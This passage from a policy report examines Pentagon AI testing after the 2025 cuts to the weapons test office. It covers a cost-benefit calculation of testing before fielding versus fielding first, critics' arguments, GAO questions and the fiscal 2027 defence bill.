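GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs, and the department agreed. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Chief Digital and AI Office, described the reorganisation more favourably. He told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving the office under Research and Engineering had been an opportunity to "move much more quickly". Both accounts could be right, since the office may have become faster at delivering AI while its small assurance team fell behind.

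### When delay costs more than a fault

In the January strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which could mean agreement among officials or an AI model behaving as its developers intended. Either way, he was claiming that delay is generally riskier.

A simple calculation shows when this is true. Let q be the chance that a new version is faulty, b the daily benefit of a good version and h the daily harm from a faulty one. A test takes T days. Without a test, a unit needs D days to notice a fault and go back to the old version. If the test would catch every fault, fielding the new version immediately is better on average when

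(1 − q) × b × T > q × h × D.

The left side is the benefit that a unit gains by not waiting for the test, and the right side is the harm it risks. Suppose the test takes 60 days. The unit might notice a fault after 8 days or after 78, which were the average delays for an image recogniser whose error rate doubled when the unit learned 20 or 2 right answers a day. Fielding first is then better if the chance of a fault is below these limits:

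| Time until the unit notices a fault | Daily harm equals daily benefit | Daily harm is ten times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 88% | 43% |
| 78 days | 43% | 7% |

Hegseth's rule is therefore reasonable for a model that drafts supply requests, because people notice mistakes quickly and a bad draft seldom does much more harm than a good one does good. The rule is much less convincing for a recogniser that helps to choose targets, because the unit may not learn for months that it has been hitting the wrong vehicles. A shorter test also strengthens the case for testing first. If the test took 10 days, the limit in the bottom right corner would fall from 7 per cent to about 1 per cent.

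The calculation favors testers because it assumes that a test catches every fault, which no real test does. It also assumes that the daily benefit stays the same. If an enemy fields a much better system during the wait, each day of delay does more harm. Officials who want to move faster worry most about this possibility.

### The critics' case

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin were the last two Senate-confirmed Directors of the Pentagon test office before the cuts. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), they argue that less testing could slow the adoption of new technology. They give the example of a drone mission that fails because the drone cannot connect through a particular network under particular conditions. Without a test report that identifies such limits, commanders would not know when they can rely on the drone and might hesitate to use it at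 all.

Kane and Chaudhry make a similar argument about the 30-day target. They say operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. Neither pair offers measurements of how testing affects adoption. Central Command's use of Claude in the campaign against Iran suggests that commanders can adopt a new kind of model quickly when they need it. In a fast campaign, trusting a model too much may be a greater danger than distrusting it.

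Schmidt and Guertin propose that the military test each software change as developers make it, use AI to coordinate tests across several laboratories, and let front-line units try small updates in a controlled and reversible way. They do not want to return to slow, separate tests. But they warn that automated tools for realistic operational testing are still immature, and they say no opaque algorithm should certify a weapon without human judgement. If the Pentagon removes experienced testers before the tools work, it may have neither the testers nor working tools.

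Their years running the office give them relevant knowledge, but also a reason to defend the office. Their warning about timing is still persuasive. Automation could eventually let 45 people oversee as much testing as 89 once did, but someone must first build and check the tools, which takes the kind of expertise the office has lost.

Kane and Chaudhry emphasise building new capacity more than restoring the old office. They point out that the Pentagon authorised more suppliers for its classified networks without adding evaluators, legal staff or test facilities to match. They argue that the Barrier Removal Board did only half of what was needed, because most of the department still lacks the people and policies to adopt AI well.

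### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the 2025 cuts "reckless and damaging". Warren and Norcross, also Democrats, asked Hegseth in August 2026 to reverse them, arguing that the department was not meeting its new legal duty to request enough money for the office. Congress had also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing, but the office had not done so by May.

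That summer the office took its unclassified annual reports off its public website. An official said the department feared that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable for future reports, since AI makes it easier to combine scattered details, but it is a weaker reason to remove old ones that had been public for years. In mid-August the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that the files were still on the site without links to them, and published its own links.

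Section 139 still requires the Director to send Congress an unclassified version of the annual report. But if the public cannot read that version, outside experts will have more trouble noticing problems such as the F-35 functions that stopped working after an update.

The House passed its defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's version failed to reach the floor after a 50 to 46 vote. By 18 September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text, according to POGO (2026). POGO did not include restoring the test office's staff among its eight priorities for the bill, although it had campaigned against the cuts.

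GAO made no formal recommendations in its June study, but it raised questions that Congress could settle in law. Besides asking about the middle-tier programmes, GAO asked whether the Director has enough authority over the office's staffing and senior posts, and whether the department needs its own store of test data. The staffing question is central to the office's independence. The law stops other officials from changing the Director's report, but in 2025 the Secretary decided how many staff would be available to write it.

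Congress could also extend section 4171 to updates likely to change how well a fielded system performs its mission, as it did for live-fire testing in 1987. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive such a rule. But each new test would need staff to plan, run and analyse it, and in June 2026 the Pentagon test office was still working out how many people it needed for its existing duties.
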